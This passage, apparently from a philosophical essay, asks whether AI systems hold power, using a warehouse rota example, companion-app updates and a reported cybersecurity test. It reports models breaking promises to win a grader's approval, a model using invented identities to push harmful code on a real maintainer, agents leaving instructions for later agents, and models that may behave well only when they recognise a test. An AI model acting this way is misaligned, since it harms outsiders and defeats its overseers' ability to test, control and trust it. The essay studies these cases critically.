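This bears on all three of Abizadeh's tests. The late snapshot's behaviour varies with what it believes the grader rewards, as one would expect if it favoured a high score. It also takes deliberate steps. In one transcript, it reasons about whether the grader would pass its work, then makes a promise and breaks it. When it keeps its promise, the supervisor's trust may be a by-product of the snapshot's pursuit of a score, just as the full warehouse could be a by-product of the log.

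It also complicates the claim that a model's goals are its makers'. The late snapshot went against what it believed OpenAI's leaders wanted. But OpenAI built the grader, so by seeking the grader's approval the model was pursuing a standard its makers had set, though not the result they wanted the standard to produce. Similarly, a pupil who learns to please examiners has a goal of their own, even though the school created it.

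Højmark and colleagues leave open whether a model seeks a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, and their definition covers both. The evidence on how the tendency grows comes from one training run, and they did not check broadly whether the fictional documents had changed the models in other ways. A functionalist would still count much of this behaviour as wanting. Someone who thinks that wanting requires caring could reply that a plant turns towards a lamp just as reliably when somebody moves it, though the plant, unlike the models, isn't responding to something it has read.

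### Which thing would do the wanting

Højmark and colleagues point out that training a model on documents produces a new model, while their conclusions are about the original. They have to assume that the two differ only in the planted beliefs. Anyone who says that "the system" wants something makes a similar assumption about what stays the same, and "the system" could refer to at least six things.

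The *weights* are the most natural candidate for engineers, who give each set a name and a version number. Some dispositions do seem to belong to the weights, since a dislike of alphabetising, for example, appears wherever people run them. But two warehouses may run the same weights with opposite instructions, one to fill the night shift and the other to shrink it. If the weights were the holder, the holder would want both outcomes. List argues that free will would belong to the whole AI system, not to the computer that runs it, just as choices are made by a person, not a brain. His reasoning seems to extend to weights, which do nothing until something runs them.

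A *running copy* avoids the contradiction because each copy has its own instructions. But it may exist for only the few seconds it takes to answer one message, and Friday's rota takes a week to arrange. A short life doesn't rule out power, since people use wills to control what happens after they die. However, nobody could say on Wednesday that a copy that ended on Monday *has* power over Friday's shift.

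Workers are more likely to think of a character, say a manager called Robin who signs the messages. Ajayi and colleagues describe a theory that language models learn many possible characters from their training text and take on one of them in conversation, as an actor does. Later research ties such characters to stable patterns inside the model, which suggests they are more than a surface performance. Still, Robin would need something stable to want. Ajayi and colleagues connect character with values that hold together over time, and note the common thought that someone whose values change radically has become, in a sense, a different person. A character also depends on other things to be able to act, and Robin could not cut anybody's hours without the software's access to the payroll.

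The *product* combines the model with its instructions, tools, logins and stored notes. It lasts longer than a copy, has a definite goal, and has the access that turns an ability into what Morriss calls ableness. List's account also suggests looking at the whole system. But researchers have mostly not tested whole products. Mazeika and colleagues questioned models that had no job, tools or memory, and a model's tendencies can look different once it has them. When Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, a separate model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". When the researchers gave the models tools and free time, the models' activities varied. Some drew fractals, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a tendency that models show in particular kinds of situation rather than a fixed trait.

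### Groups of copies, and the company

A *group of copies* could also be the holder. Abizadeh describes three assassins who push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two are strong enough to do it, so no single push is necessary or sufficient, but each assassin has some power together with the others. Three copies of a model that vote on cuts in hours, where two votes are enough to approve a cut, would be in the same position if each copy were an agent.

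A further question is whether the group is also an agent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that some groups are. As List summarises the argument, a suitably organised group can meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires, with people playing the role that neurons play in a brain. Chai and Railton agree that an organised group can consist of agents and also be one. To qualify, fifty identical rota programs in fifty warehouses would have to share information and settle on common aims. Behaving alike isn't enough, since fifty thermostats can do that without being a group agent.

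A well-known puzzle about majority voting shows why such a group can differ from its members. Three copies, each with information from a different part of the warehouse, must decide whether to call in reserve workers. They have agreed to do so only if orders are high and staff are short.

| | Are orders high? | Are staff short? | Call in reserves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
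| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each copy's are consistent. To have a coherent view, the group needs a rule other than voting on every question. It could vote on the first two questions and draw the conclusion from those answers. It would then call in reserves even though two of its three members judged against it. The judgments of most of the copies would not explain why a worker was called in. The explanation depends on how the group reaches decisions, which is a reason to count the group as the agent.

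The same reasoning applies to the *company with its systems*. List reports that economists explain firms as agents that pursue profit, and he thinks corporations meet his conditions for free will. The philosopher Kendy Hess considered the worry that companies are puppets "dancing on strings controlled by external forces", and concluded that they act from their own reasons. If that is right, the software may be roughly like one of the company's departments. The company wants a full night shift and sends messages through the model. Its wants could pass Abizadeh's tests even if the model wanted nothing.

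### The night the vendor replaces the model

The choice among these candidates makes little difference while everything stays the same. But suppose the vendor replaces the model on Thursday night. The product keeps its name, logins, target of 60 workers and notes. One note records that the old model promised a worker called Amina this Friday off if she worked three Sundays. She has worked them, but on Friday morning the new model puts her on the night shift.

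| If the holder is | Then, overnight, |
|---|---|
| The weights | One holder lost its power over Amina and another gained a similar power |
| A running copy | Nothing special happened, since copies were ending and starting all week |
| The character | Robin went back on a promise, or a new character took over Robin's name |
| The product | The same holder changed its behaviour |
| A group of copies | The group ended, or it replaced all its members, depending on what made it a group |
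| The company | The holder kept its power and changed its equipment |

The promise-breaking experiment suggests that such a change is realistic. With the same fictional documents and the grader rewarding completion, the early snapshot of o3 broke its promise in 40% of runs and the late one in 87%. Both came from a single training run, and a company could have sold them under one name. If a product had switched from the early snapshot to the late one, it would have kept its memory of every promise but broken promises more than twice as often.

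The product is probably the best candidate if the software holds any power of its own, because workers deal with it from week to week and the logins belong to it. But then the holder's wants can change completely overnight, without its having learned anything or changed its mind for a reason. The landlord may be fickle too, but his tenants can usually tell that they are dealing with the same man. Amina can't tell from the name at the bottom of the message whether the thing that promised her a free Friday still exists, so if she wants somebody to keep the promise, she will have to ask the company.

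## Whether control by designers, deployers and regulators leaves the system any power of its own

If Amina complains, someone at the company can give her the Friday off, rewrite the model's instructions or switch the model off. The vendor can replace it again next Thursday. It is tempting to conclude that a thing other people can rewrite and unplug has no power over anybody, and that Amina's dispute is really with the people who control it. The argument for this transmission view has three steps:

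1. Other parties can specify what an AI system does, alter it and stop it, so it works under their effective control.
2. Power used under another party's effective control belongs to that party.
3. So an AI system has no power of its own.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the system wants anything. Someone who thinks the rota system really aims at a full shift could still accept the argument. Critics have to show either that the control is less effective than it sounds, or that a party can be under another's control and still have power.

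### The company behind the companion

Some of the best evidence that companies control their systems comes from changes to products that people treat as friends. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) describes such changes. In February 2023 Luka updated Replika, an app in which users talk to a named AI companion, so that it no longer took part in sexually explicit roleplay. People who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it "cold" and "distant". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and its replies became markedly more flattering, even about harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic" and reversed the update within days. Users could not prevent or undo either change from inside the conversation.

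Lange says the provider has *constitutive control* over such a system, by which he means three capacities together. The provider determines how the system responds, through its design and continuing instructions. It can alter those responses without the system consenting or resisting. And it can end the companion's continuing identity. People have weaker versions of these capacities over one another. An employer shapes how someone behaves at work, and a therapist may change how she thinks about her friends, but neither can rewrite her personality overnight, and she can resist them. Lange thinks no outsider to a human relationship has all three capacities.

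Lange doesn't think it matters that nobody at Luka chose each sentence a companion wrote. The provider controls the range within which the system improvises, and can change or withdraw it. A jazz musician also improvises within a tradition, but the tradition doesn't control her playing in this way. Users often choose a companion's name and character, but only from what the provider allows.

All of this supports the first step of the transmission argument, but it supports the second less than one might expect. Lange concludes that the provider has power over the relationship. He describes his claims as structural and says he makes none about what the AI is. His conclusion is compatible with a Replika companion having influence over the person attached to it, and the grief after the update suggests that it had a good deal.

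Lange also notes that a companion is usually a composite of models, instructions, filters and stored memories, sometimes from different companies. He thinks this strengthens his case, since each component gives a provider another way to revise the interaction. But it also divides control among the companies involved. If the company that supplies the model changes it, the company that runs the app may be as surprised as its users.

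### Objectives and permissions

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026), an independent researcher, argues that AI agents inside companies move the main leverage to whoever controls their objectives and permissions, rather than eliminating power within the organisation. Shariff draws on Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the probability that anyone will obey it. An organisation chart shows who has the right to give commands, but it may be a poor guide to how likely people are to obey them.

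One policy Shariff discusses, taken from earlier work on modelling organisations, lets a treasurer pay invoices but requires a department head's consent for those above $500. Suppose an agent takes over the treasurer's job, and the technician who sets its spending limit types 5,000 instead of 500. Under the policy, the department head still decides whether to pay a $3,000 invoice, but nobody asks her. The technician has unintentionally changed who decides. A human treasurer would probably have questioned the new limit. Shariff thinks that human judgment used to make up for many such gaps between the rules and the systems that apply them, and that agents remove this judgment.

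Shariff proposes a score for the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice, but has not yet tried it on a real organisation. The idea is useful here because it also applies to controllers. An employer may have every right to overrule her software but rarely be in a position to do so. Shariff also calls control of objectives and permissions the *primary* site of leverage, which allows for leverage elsewhere.

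### Lazar's verdict on chatbots

Lazar accepts the second step of the argument. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, he writes, then they are the ones with power, and a system that only applies rules they wrote may be no more than their tool. What he doubts is that they always have such control. A system may get its programming from its own learning, and work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to keep up with. Then perhaps the system itself exercises power. He offers a rough test, on which A very likely has power over B if

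- A can substantially affect B,
- A could do otherwise, and
- A is not under the effective control of some other agent.

In 2024 he called chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

Small effects can add up to meet the requirement of a substantial effect. Lazar imagines someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent. This person has very little power over any one voter but could decide the result in an evenly divided electorate. Lazar can also draw on List's argument about coarser levels of description to say that even a deterministic program could do otherwise.

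Lange's facts make it doubtful that ChatGPT meets the requirement about control. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT treated its users and changed it back within days. If that counts as effective control, ChatGPT fails the test. Failing doesn't prove that ChatGPT lacks power, since Lazar says only that whatever passes the test very likely has power. But he also says that when designers or deployers are in effective control, the power is theirs. Some examples in the same chapter also support attributing the power to the companies. When a model refuses to draw a celebrity's face, Lazar describes the result as "using the model to govern users", which makes the company the one that governs.

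Lazar could reply that the ability to change tomorrow's answers is not control over today's. Suppose a chatbot answers 2 million health questions a day, and an update makes it too reassuring. The provider takes three days to notice and restore the old version. By then the chatbot has sent

3 × 2,000,000 = 6,000,000 replies.

The provider is in control over the course of a month, but not within a single afternoon. It ended the episode, but that did not help a man who ignored his chest pain on the second day because the chatbot told him not to worry.

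The two updates also differ in whether the provider got what it wanted. Luka decided that companions would stop taking part in explicit roleplay, and they stopped, so it is natural to say that Luka used the app to exercise power over its users. OpenAI's update caused several days of flattery that the company didn't want, so it seems wrong to say that OpenAI exercised power over users by flattering them. Lazar's verdict is therefore too broad. It is plausible for influence that the provider neither chose nor noticed in time, but much less plausible for a refusal that the provider wrote into its policy.

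### A fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further than Lazar by counting certain advanced AI systems as a societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that these systems wield power themselves, whereas the printing press amplified the power of those who already had some. That power may be economic or physical, or it may be authority, control over what people know, or influence over the stories they tell. Their claim is "functional, not ontological". It rests on what the systems do, such as making decisions with serious consequences and coordinating activity on a large scale, and doesn't imply that they are persons.

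One of their reasons, that the outcomes are not fully attributable to any single human actor, is weak. An outcome can lack a single human author because thousands of people produced it together. A bank run, for example, is not fully attributable to any one depositor, since each withdraws only her own money, but nobody considers the run itself a social actor.

Their comparison with enterprises is better. Shareholders can replace a company's board, regulators can fine it and a court can wind it up, yet nobody concludes that an oil company has no power. States and companies show that a party can be under considerable control and still hold power. The comparison is limited, though, because enterprises run most advanced AI systems and are already included as actors in the scheme. If a company has decided what its system will do, counting the system as another actor counts the same power twice.

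### The minister who can lose her job tonight

An older example also counts against the claim that power under control belongs to the controller. Suppose a prime minister can dismiss any minister at any time, without giving a reason. On Monday his minister of mines refuses a company a licence, and the company abandons a project that would have employed 200 people. The prime minister could have dismissed her on Sunday, but he was busy with the budget. If her power belonged to him because he could remove her, lobbying her would have been a waste of time, yet almost everyone would say that the company's lobbyists were right to approach her. She has power for as long as she is in office, however briefly.

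A defender of the transmission argument might say that the prime minister doesn't control her effectively, because she can argue with him or leak his letters, and he would lose votes by dismissing her. An AI system can do none of this, which is why Lange's second capacity mentions resistance.

Suppose the prime minister has a drug that would change a minister's convictions overnight without her noticing, but he has never used it on her. When she refuses the licence, she is still the one who has weighed the case, and the company would still have had to persuade her. The drug gives him a further power, over her, but it doesn't seem to take hers away. It also doesn't matter much if he used the drug once, before he appointed her, to make her care about rivers. He would have given her an aim, as the adviser gave the devout tyrant his, but she would still be deciding which mines threaten which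 rivers.

Suppose instead that he rings her every morning and tells her which licences to refuse, and she signs the papers. Most people would say the power is his and she only passes it on. His ability to dismiss or drug her hasn't changed, so the difference is that he now makes the decisions.

This shows that the transmission argument is ambiguous. "Effective control" can mean that a party determines what is done, or that it could step in and change it. The argument's second step is plausible if the controller determines the decision, but the minister is a counterexample if the controller could only step in. Lange's cases mostly show that providers of AI systems could step in. The conclusion would require showing, for each decision, that someone other than the system had determined it.

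The prime minister put the minister in a position to decide and kept a higher position. The minister's power is still her own even though someone else can take it away, and the same is true of the key's power to open a door. The argument therefore still fails when the phrase "of its own" is added.

### Four kinds of control

Whether a controller settles a decision depends on the kind of control it has. *Specifying* means fixing beforehand what a system is to do and what it may do, by training it, instructing it or setting its permissions. *Steering* means adjusting it in response to how it behaves. *Vetoing* means blocking a particular decision before it takes effect, and *terminating* means shutting the system down. At the invented warehouse, the vendor (the designer), the employer (the deployer) and the labour authority (the regulator) might share them out like this:

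| Control | Vendor | Employer | Labour authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Chooses the model and the default settings | Sets the staffing target and gives access to the payroll | Sets general limits, such as a minimum notice period |
| Steering | Releases updates | Changes the target from week to week | Orders changes after an inspection |
| Vetoing | Only through automatic filters on messages | The supervisor strikes names off the list | Rarely, and usually after the shift is over |
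| Terminating | Withdraws the product | Switches the system off | Suspends its use |

All three parties can terminate the system, but this is the clumsiest control they have. The labour authority could get Amina her free Friday by suspending the system, but that would suspend everyone else's rota as well. If doing the rota by hand would cost the employer £4,000 a week, she has a reason to put up with any week's decisions that cost her less than that. That figure will rise as more of her other software comes to rely on the rota, so on Emerson's account her control weakens as her dependence grows.

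Specifying can settle a decision completely, as when the employer orders that nobody under 18 works at night. But she can't write a rule for every worker on every night, and she bought the system to avoid having to. Steering comes after the event, so it can change next month's rota but can't give a worker back a lost night's sleep. The remaining control is the veto, which only the supervisor can use in time.

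### What five overrides in a hundred can show

The supervisor overrides 5 in 100 assignments. A manager might cite this figure to prove that a human being is in charge, and a union might cite it to prove that she has given up. It supports neither of them. Suppose that she never strikes out a good assignment. Then the override rate is the share of assignments that are bad, multiplied by the share of the bad ones that she catches. Two very different warehouses produce the same figure:

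- good system, careful supervisor: 0.05 × 1.00 = 0.05
- bad system, careless supervisor: 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05

The careful supervisor has looked at the other 95 assignments and agrees with them, so she is deciding who works tonight, using the system's suggestions. The careless supervisor has let 45 bad assignments through because she trusts the system or wants to go home, which leaves the decision to the system.

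The employer could find out which she has. If the supervisor approves 100 assignments in five minutes, she spends three seconds on each, which is not long enough to check whether someone has a sick child. Or the employer could slip 20 assignments into the list that anyone paying attention would reject, such as workers who are on leave. The careful supervisor will strike out all 20, and the careless one about 2. (Somebody should then cancel the other 18.)

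A low override rate may also result from earlier control. If the vendor trained the system on the supervisor's past overrides, the system may have stopped proposing what she would refuse. Then she could approve the whole list without reading it and still get roughly what she wants. To test this, she would have to change her standards and see whether the list changes too.

She may also lack what Morriss calls ableness. If the screen shows her the names without the reasons, or if her manager asks her to explain every change, she has a veto that she can't use well, but the company will still record a human decision under its policy.

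### Instrument, delegate and holder in its own right

A system under control may be in one of three positions. It is an *instrument* if it carries out what somebody else has settled, as a payroll program does when it deducts the sum a manager has typed in. (In Latour's terms, it is an intermediary and not a mediator.) It is a *delegate with discretion* if it makes choices left open by the person who gave it its position and can take that position back, as the minister of mines does. It would be a *holder in its own right* if it needed nobody's continuing permission. Sparrow's superintelligence would be one, but few human beings ever have been, since even Hobbes's sovereign relies on her subjects.

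The same system can be an instrument for one decision and have discretion over another. The old rota program, which sorted workers by the date of their last night shift, was an instrument throughout. The version built on a language model has no say in how many people work on Friday, because the employer set the target of 60. If she leaves the names open, it has discretion over all of them. If her rules fix 58 of the 60 names, it can still choose the last two from the other 42 workers, which it can do in

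(42 × 41) / 2 = 861 ways.

For those 42 people, Friday still depends on what the system picks.

However, discretion requires more than a gap in the instructions. If the employer filled the last two places by drawing names from a hat, the outcome would be open until the draw, but nobody would call the hat a delegate. A delegate chooses for reasons, so whether the rota system can be one depends on whether it is an agent. The transmission argument was supposed to make that question unnecessary, but it doesn't. Its failure to show that a controlled system has no power doesn't show that any particular system has some.

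### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well seven AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the models acted against real people and organisations outside the test in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. In the most serious case, the model tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project, and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

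The maintainer's refusal limits how much power anyone can have had in this case. By Dahl's measure, the model had no power over the maintainer's decision, because the maintainer would have rejected harmful code even without the pressure. Like Abizadeh's refused leader, the model got a response but not the intended one. AISI warned, though, that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, so a more hurried maintainer might have given in. The model could certainly act on the public internet, approach strangers and take up their time. The possible holders of that power are the model, AISI and Anthropic.

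### The institute as holder

On paper, AISI has a good claim to have held the power. It set the task. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour, because it wanted to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It did not tell them to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models with alignment training would not need such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within the rules. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that, with open internet access and no filters, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". Shariff also places the leverage with AISI, which controlled the agents' objectives and permissions. When its security team raised the alarm on 28 July, AISI ended all the runs within an hour.

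But the conduct had begun on 25 July. For three days AISI could have stopped it but didn't, because it didn't know the conduct was happening. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and the alert came from general monitoring of network traffic. So AISI had specified the task and could terminate the runs, but had no working veto in between. It also didn't want anyone to deceive the maintainer, so it fails Abizadeh's welcome test. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". It also reports that the model behaved this way in some runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

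Ending a run would not always have ended the agent's influence. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had set up, and later agents found and followed them. An official who has lost her job can have this kind of influence through the notes she leaves for her successor.

An AI system can also have permissions that nobody decided to give it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's test with three incidents the company had reported in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone controlled those models' permissions, but the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

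### Anthropic as holder

Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so if anyone has the first of Lange's capacities, Anthropic does. It had little other control over the model during the test, because AISI chose the challenge, ran the model on its own systems and had switched off Anthropic's filters.

Anthropic's October account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It would be odd to say that Anthropic was exercising power over the maintainer through the model when it wanted nothing of the kind. The company may still be to blame for how it trained the model, but one can be to blame for a thing's behaviour without exercising power through it, as a horse's owner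 may be when the horse bolts and tramples people.

Anthropic can also alter its models, and later ones seem to show how well this works. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reports how often each of eight models tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, in none.

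That looks like Lange's power to rewrite a system's dispositions. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. If the newer models behave well because they recognise tests, Anthropic has less control over what they do in ordinary use than the fall from 60% to 0.3% suggests.

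### The model as holder

If a delegate makes choices that its controller left open, the model looks like one, because nobody told it to approach the maintainer. In October, AISI (2026) explained that test environments have to prevent harm however a model behaves, but that it had investigated the model's alignment as well as AISI's own security because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, so it matters whether the models respect the limits they are given.

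Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood those limits. During the original test, it had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer. After about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After sixteen, it still attacked in every run. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

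The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The ban was enough in the other 22, so AISI had a means of control in July that it hadn't used. But a controller whose explicit ban fails about one time in eight has not determined what the system will do. An operator would normally put the ban in the instructions rather than the summary, and it might well work better there.

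Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of notes for AI coding assistants, although a human who uses such an assistant would keep the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive is finishing the task. If so, the model resembles an official who reads her instructions as permitting whatever she has already started. The evidence comes only from cybersecurity challenges, and largely from the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behavior.

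Under Lazar's test, whether the model had power depends on the date. It affected a few outsiders, but not very substantially. It could apparently have done otherwise, since it stayed within the limits set for it in 34 of its 43 runs. It was not under effective control between 25 July and the morning of 28 July, but it plainly was an hour after the alarm. Any power it had was therefore that of a delegate who exceeded her instructions, not power held in its own right. If Mythos 5 is an agent, it is the best candidate for having exercised whatever power there was over the maintainer, while AISI had power over the model and Anthropic had power over what sort of model it was. If it is not an agent, nobody exercised power over the maintainer, and AISI and Anthropic are more like people who left a dangerous machine running near a road.

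When Mythos 5 held back from attacking in the simulated challenges, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back because of practical obstacles is under control only as long as those obstacles are enough to stop it.

AISI is now tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These changes would give AISI the veto it lacked. In July the maintainer, who had no part in the test and no control over the model, used a veto to keep the harmful code out.

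## Whether the answer depends on why one asks

The maintainer who refused the harmful code, a lawyer looking for someone to sue and a member of parliament drafting a law on AI could all ask how much power the model had, but they would want to know different things. Morriss asked why anyone needs a concept of power in the first place. As Hayward and Lukes report his answer, people have three kinds of purpose:

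- *Practical.* They want to know what they and others can do, so that they can get the outcomes they want.
- *Moral.* They want to know whom to hold responsible for outcomes that affect other people.
- *Evaluative.* They want to judge a society by how far it frees its citizens from the power of others, and how far it gives them the power to meet their own needs.

If these purposes call for different facts, an AI system might count as powerful for one of them and not for another.

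### Planning, blaming and judging

Brian Barry's example of a practical reason to ask who has power is that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. Similarly, a worker who wants Friday off needs to know what the rota system can do to her and what would change its decision. If the employer's rules leave the last two places on the rota for the system to fill, a message to the system about a sick child may work better than a letter to the employer. It makes little difference to her plans whether the system holds power or only passes it on, but it does matter whether the system pursues goals, because that affects what it will do next. For the same reason, a maintainer who blocks an AI agent's fake account needs to know whether the agent will come back with another.

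Someone assigning blame needs to find a party that could have acted otherwise and can answer for what it did, by explaining the decision, making amends or accepting a penalty. List's account of choice may let the rota system meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because the system can write Amina an apology but has no money to compensate her and nothing obvious to lose if a court fines it. The model that promised her a free Friday was also gone by the time she needed it. Her employer can answer for the assignment even without having seen it.

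Someone judging a society starts by asking who is subject to whom. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, holds that power relations are more legitimate the more they enable the people they affect to help reshape them. By that standard, a warehouse with a strong union contract does better than one without, even if both run the same software. But Morriss's evaluative purpose also covers what people have the power to do, and software can add to that. A translation program that lets an immigrant read her lease gives her a power she lacked, although she may come to depend on the company that runs it.

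*A Broad Definition of Agential Power* proposes one definition for both descriptive and normative purposes: agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This works well for a minister of mines, since a lobbyist who wants a licence and a voter who wants someone to blame both care about what she can decide. The definition fits a program that controls a sluice gate less well, because the villagers below need to know whether the program can open the gate, and the flooding would be the same whether or not it did so voluntarily.

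Lukes and Haglund doubt that any conception of power is neutral, and think that even definitions offered as purely analytic involve a moral and political viewpoint. If they are right, the choice of purpose in asking about power is not neutral either. For example, an employer who says that only the practical question matters has set aside the question her workers are most likely to ask.

### Menge's search for a stable capacity

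If people who ask about power for different purposes are asking about different facts, "power" may not name any single thing. Menge (2018) reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds in *The role of power in social explanation*. Bertrand Russell thought that power was as fundamental to social science as energy is to physics. Menge argues that to play that role, power would have to be a *stable causal capacity*, one that tends to have its characteristic effect in many different situations, as aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches does.

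He gives an example of an ability that isn't stable. A boss can make her staff work overtime because they fear she will fire them. But her firings take effect only because everyone else at the company likes her so much that they can't bear to see her sad. She really can get people to work late, but she would lose this ability if they liked her less, and knowing how she does it won't help anyone understand other bosses.

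Menge considers three things that might make power stable. The first is force. A robber with a gun can often get a wallet without anyone's help. But if she makes her victim sign over the deed to a house, she gets the house only if other people treat the signature as valid. Threats that don't involve force don't explain stable power either, since a threat to fire someone works only if the boss already has the power to fire.

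The second is resources. Resources that deter a nuclear attack are unlikely to change another country's trade policy, so it is hard to say in general which resources give power. Having a resource also depends on other people. A farmer can use a well only if her neighbours let her.

The third is collective acceptance, which would have to survive a change in circumstances. Lukes thinks people may accept their position because the powerful have shaped their beliefs. Menge replies that something must keep those beliefs in place, which seems to require that the powerful already have status, resources or force. People may instead accept someone's authority for good reasons. Menge imagines an employee-owned company whose members authorise one person to assign the daily work. The members may stop accepting her decisions if they find better jobs or stop caring about the company, and each may be tempted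 to leave the cooperating to the others.

So each candidate either explains too little or assumes the power it was supposed to explain. Menge admits that this argument isn't decisive, since some combination of the three might be stable. But anyone who proposes one would have to show that it stays stable when social conditions change.

His argument counts against giving an AI system a single power score and expecting it to hold in other settings. At the invented warehouse, the system's assignments made a difference of 0.70 to attendance. The same software might make a difference of only 0.10 at a hospital, because its nurses could find other work within a week.

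### What dropping the word would cost

Many useful words would fail Menge's test. "Poison" is one, since cyanide, lead and snake venom harm the body through quite different mechanisms. The word is still useful on a bottle because it groups substances by what they can do to people, which is what the parent of a small child needs to know.

Menge leaves room for a use of this kind. "Power" can be shorthand for a complicated arrangement in a particular place, and the people in it arguably need the word to navigate it. He also allows for theories of moderate scope, such as one about what force does in mostly peaceful democracies. He notes Morriss's suggestion that talk of power can show where to look for an explanation without providing one. For example, a journalist who hears that tenants fear one letting agent far more than another knows to start with that agent, before she knows whether the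 reason is money, violence or a relative in the police.

The word "power" is hard to replace with a list of mechanisms, such as the rota system's ability to cut hours or the supervisor's ability to write a bad reference. Suppose a new law forbids cutting hours as a punishment, and the employer has the system give the worst shifts to the same workers instead. The list would show one mechanism removed and an unrelated one added. The workers would want to say that the employer still has the same hold over them, which is difficult to say without the word "power" or a synonym.

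Using the word "power" also has effects. According to the Danish research institute DIIS, a chapter by the political scientist Stefano Guzzini examines the consequences of framing the world in terms of power. In ordinary arguments, for example, calling someone powerful often implies that they could have done something about a problem, and raises the question of why they didn't.

### Who answers for a system

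Lukes thinks this is part of the point of attributing power. In his dialogue with Hayward, he distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. People who are *morally* responsible deserve praise or blame. People who are *politically* responsible have to account for what they did or failed to do, and may have to put it right. *Legal* responsibility depends on the law. *Historical* responsibility depends on tracing a major event to somebody's actions, as when historians trace the rise of Nazism to the treaty makers at Versailles. Moral and historical responsibility normally require having helped to cause the outcome, but legal and political responsibility don't. A company officer may be legally responsible for a bankruptcy she did nothing to cause, so her responsibility is poor evidence of how much power she had.

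Calling AI systems powerful may hide the people behind them. Hayward and Lukes end their dialogue with a scene from *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says that another driver would take his place, that his orders come from the bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. "Maybe there's nobody to shoot," he says. A driverless tractor would suit the bank even better, because the farmer could not shame it or beg it to wait until morning. And if he came to think that the machine had power over him, he might never ask about the bank.

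The opposite worry is that saying only people can have power hides effects that nobody controls. Hayward's example is the American mortgage market. From the start of its mortgage programme until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new housing, and less than 2% of those mortgages went to African Americans. It was easy then to say who was using power over whom. By 2008 no federal agency discriminated in this way, but old patterns of investment and the boundaries between towns still put black families at a disadvantage. Someone looking for a culprit that year might have found none and decided that nothing was wrong.

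Something similar could happen with hiring software. Suppose 500 firms use programs that learn from past hires, and all the programs come to mark down people who took time off to look after a parent. No employer or vendor chose this. It wouldn't help these applicants to say that the programs have the power, or that only people have power and none of them used it here. It would be more useful to ask who could change the outcome. Lukes holds that people who can help to remedy an injustice are to that extent responsible and powerful, even if they did nothing to cause it. In this case that might be a legislature or a group of large employers acting together, though perhaps no single firm.

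### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts have to decide who pays without waiting for philosophers to agree about power. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot suggested that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. A page that the chatbot linked to said the opposite. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and later said that an employee had put the reduced fare at about $380 each way. The difference was

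794.98 + 845.38 − (2 × 380) = $880.36,

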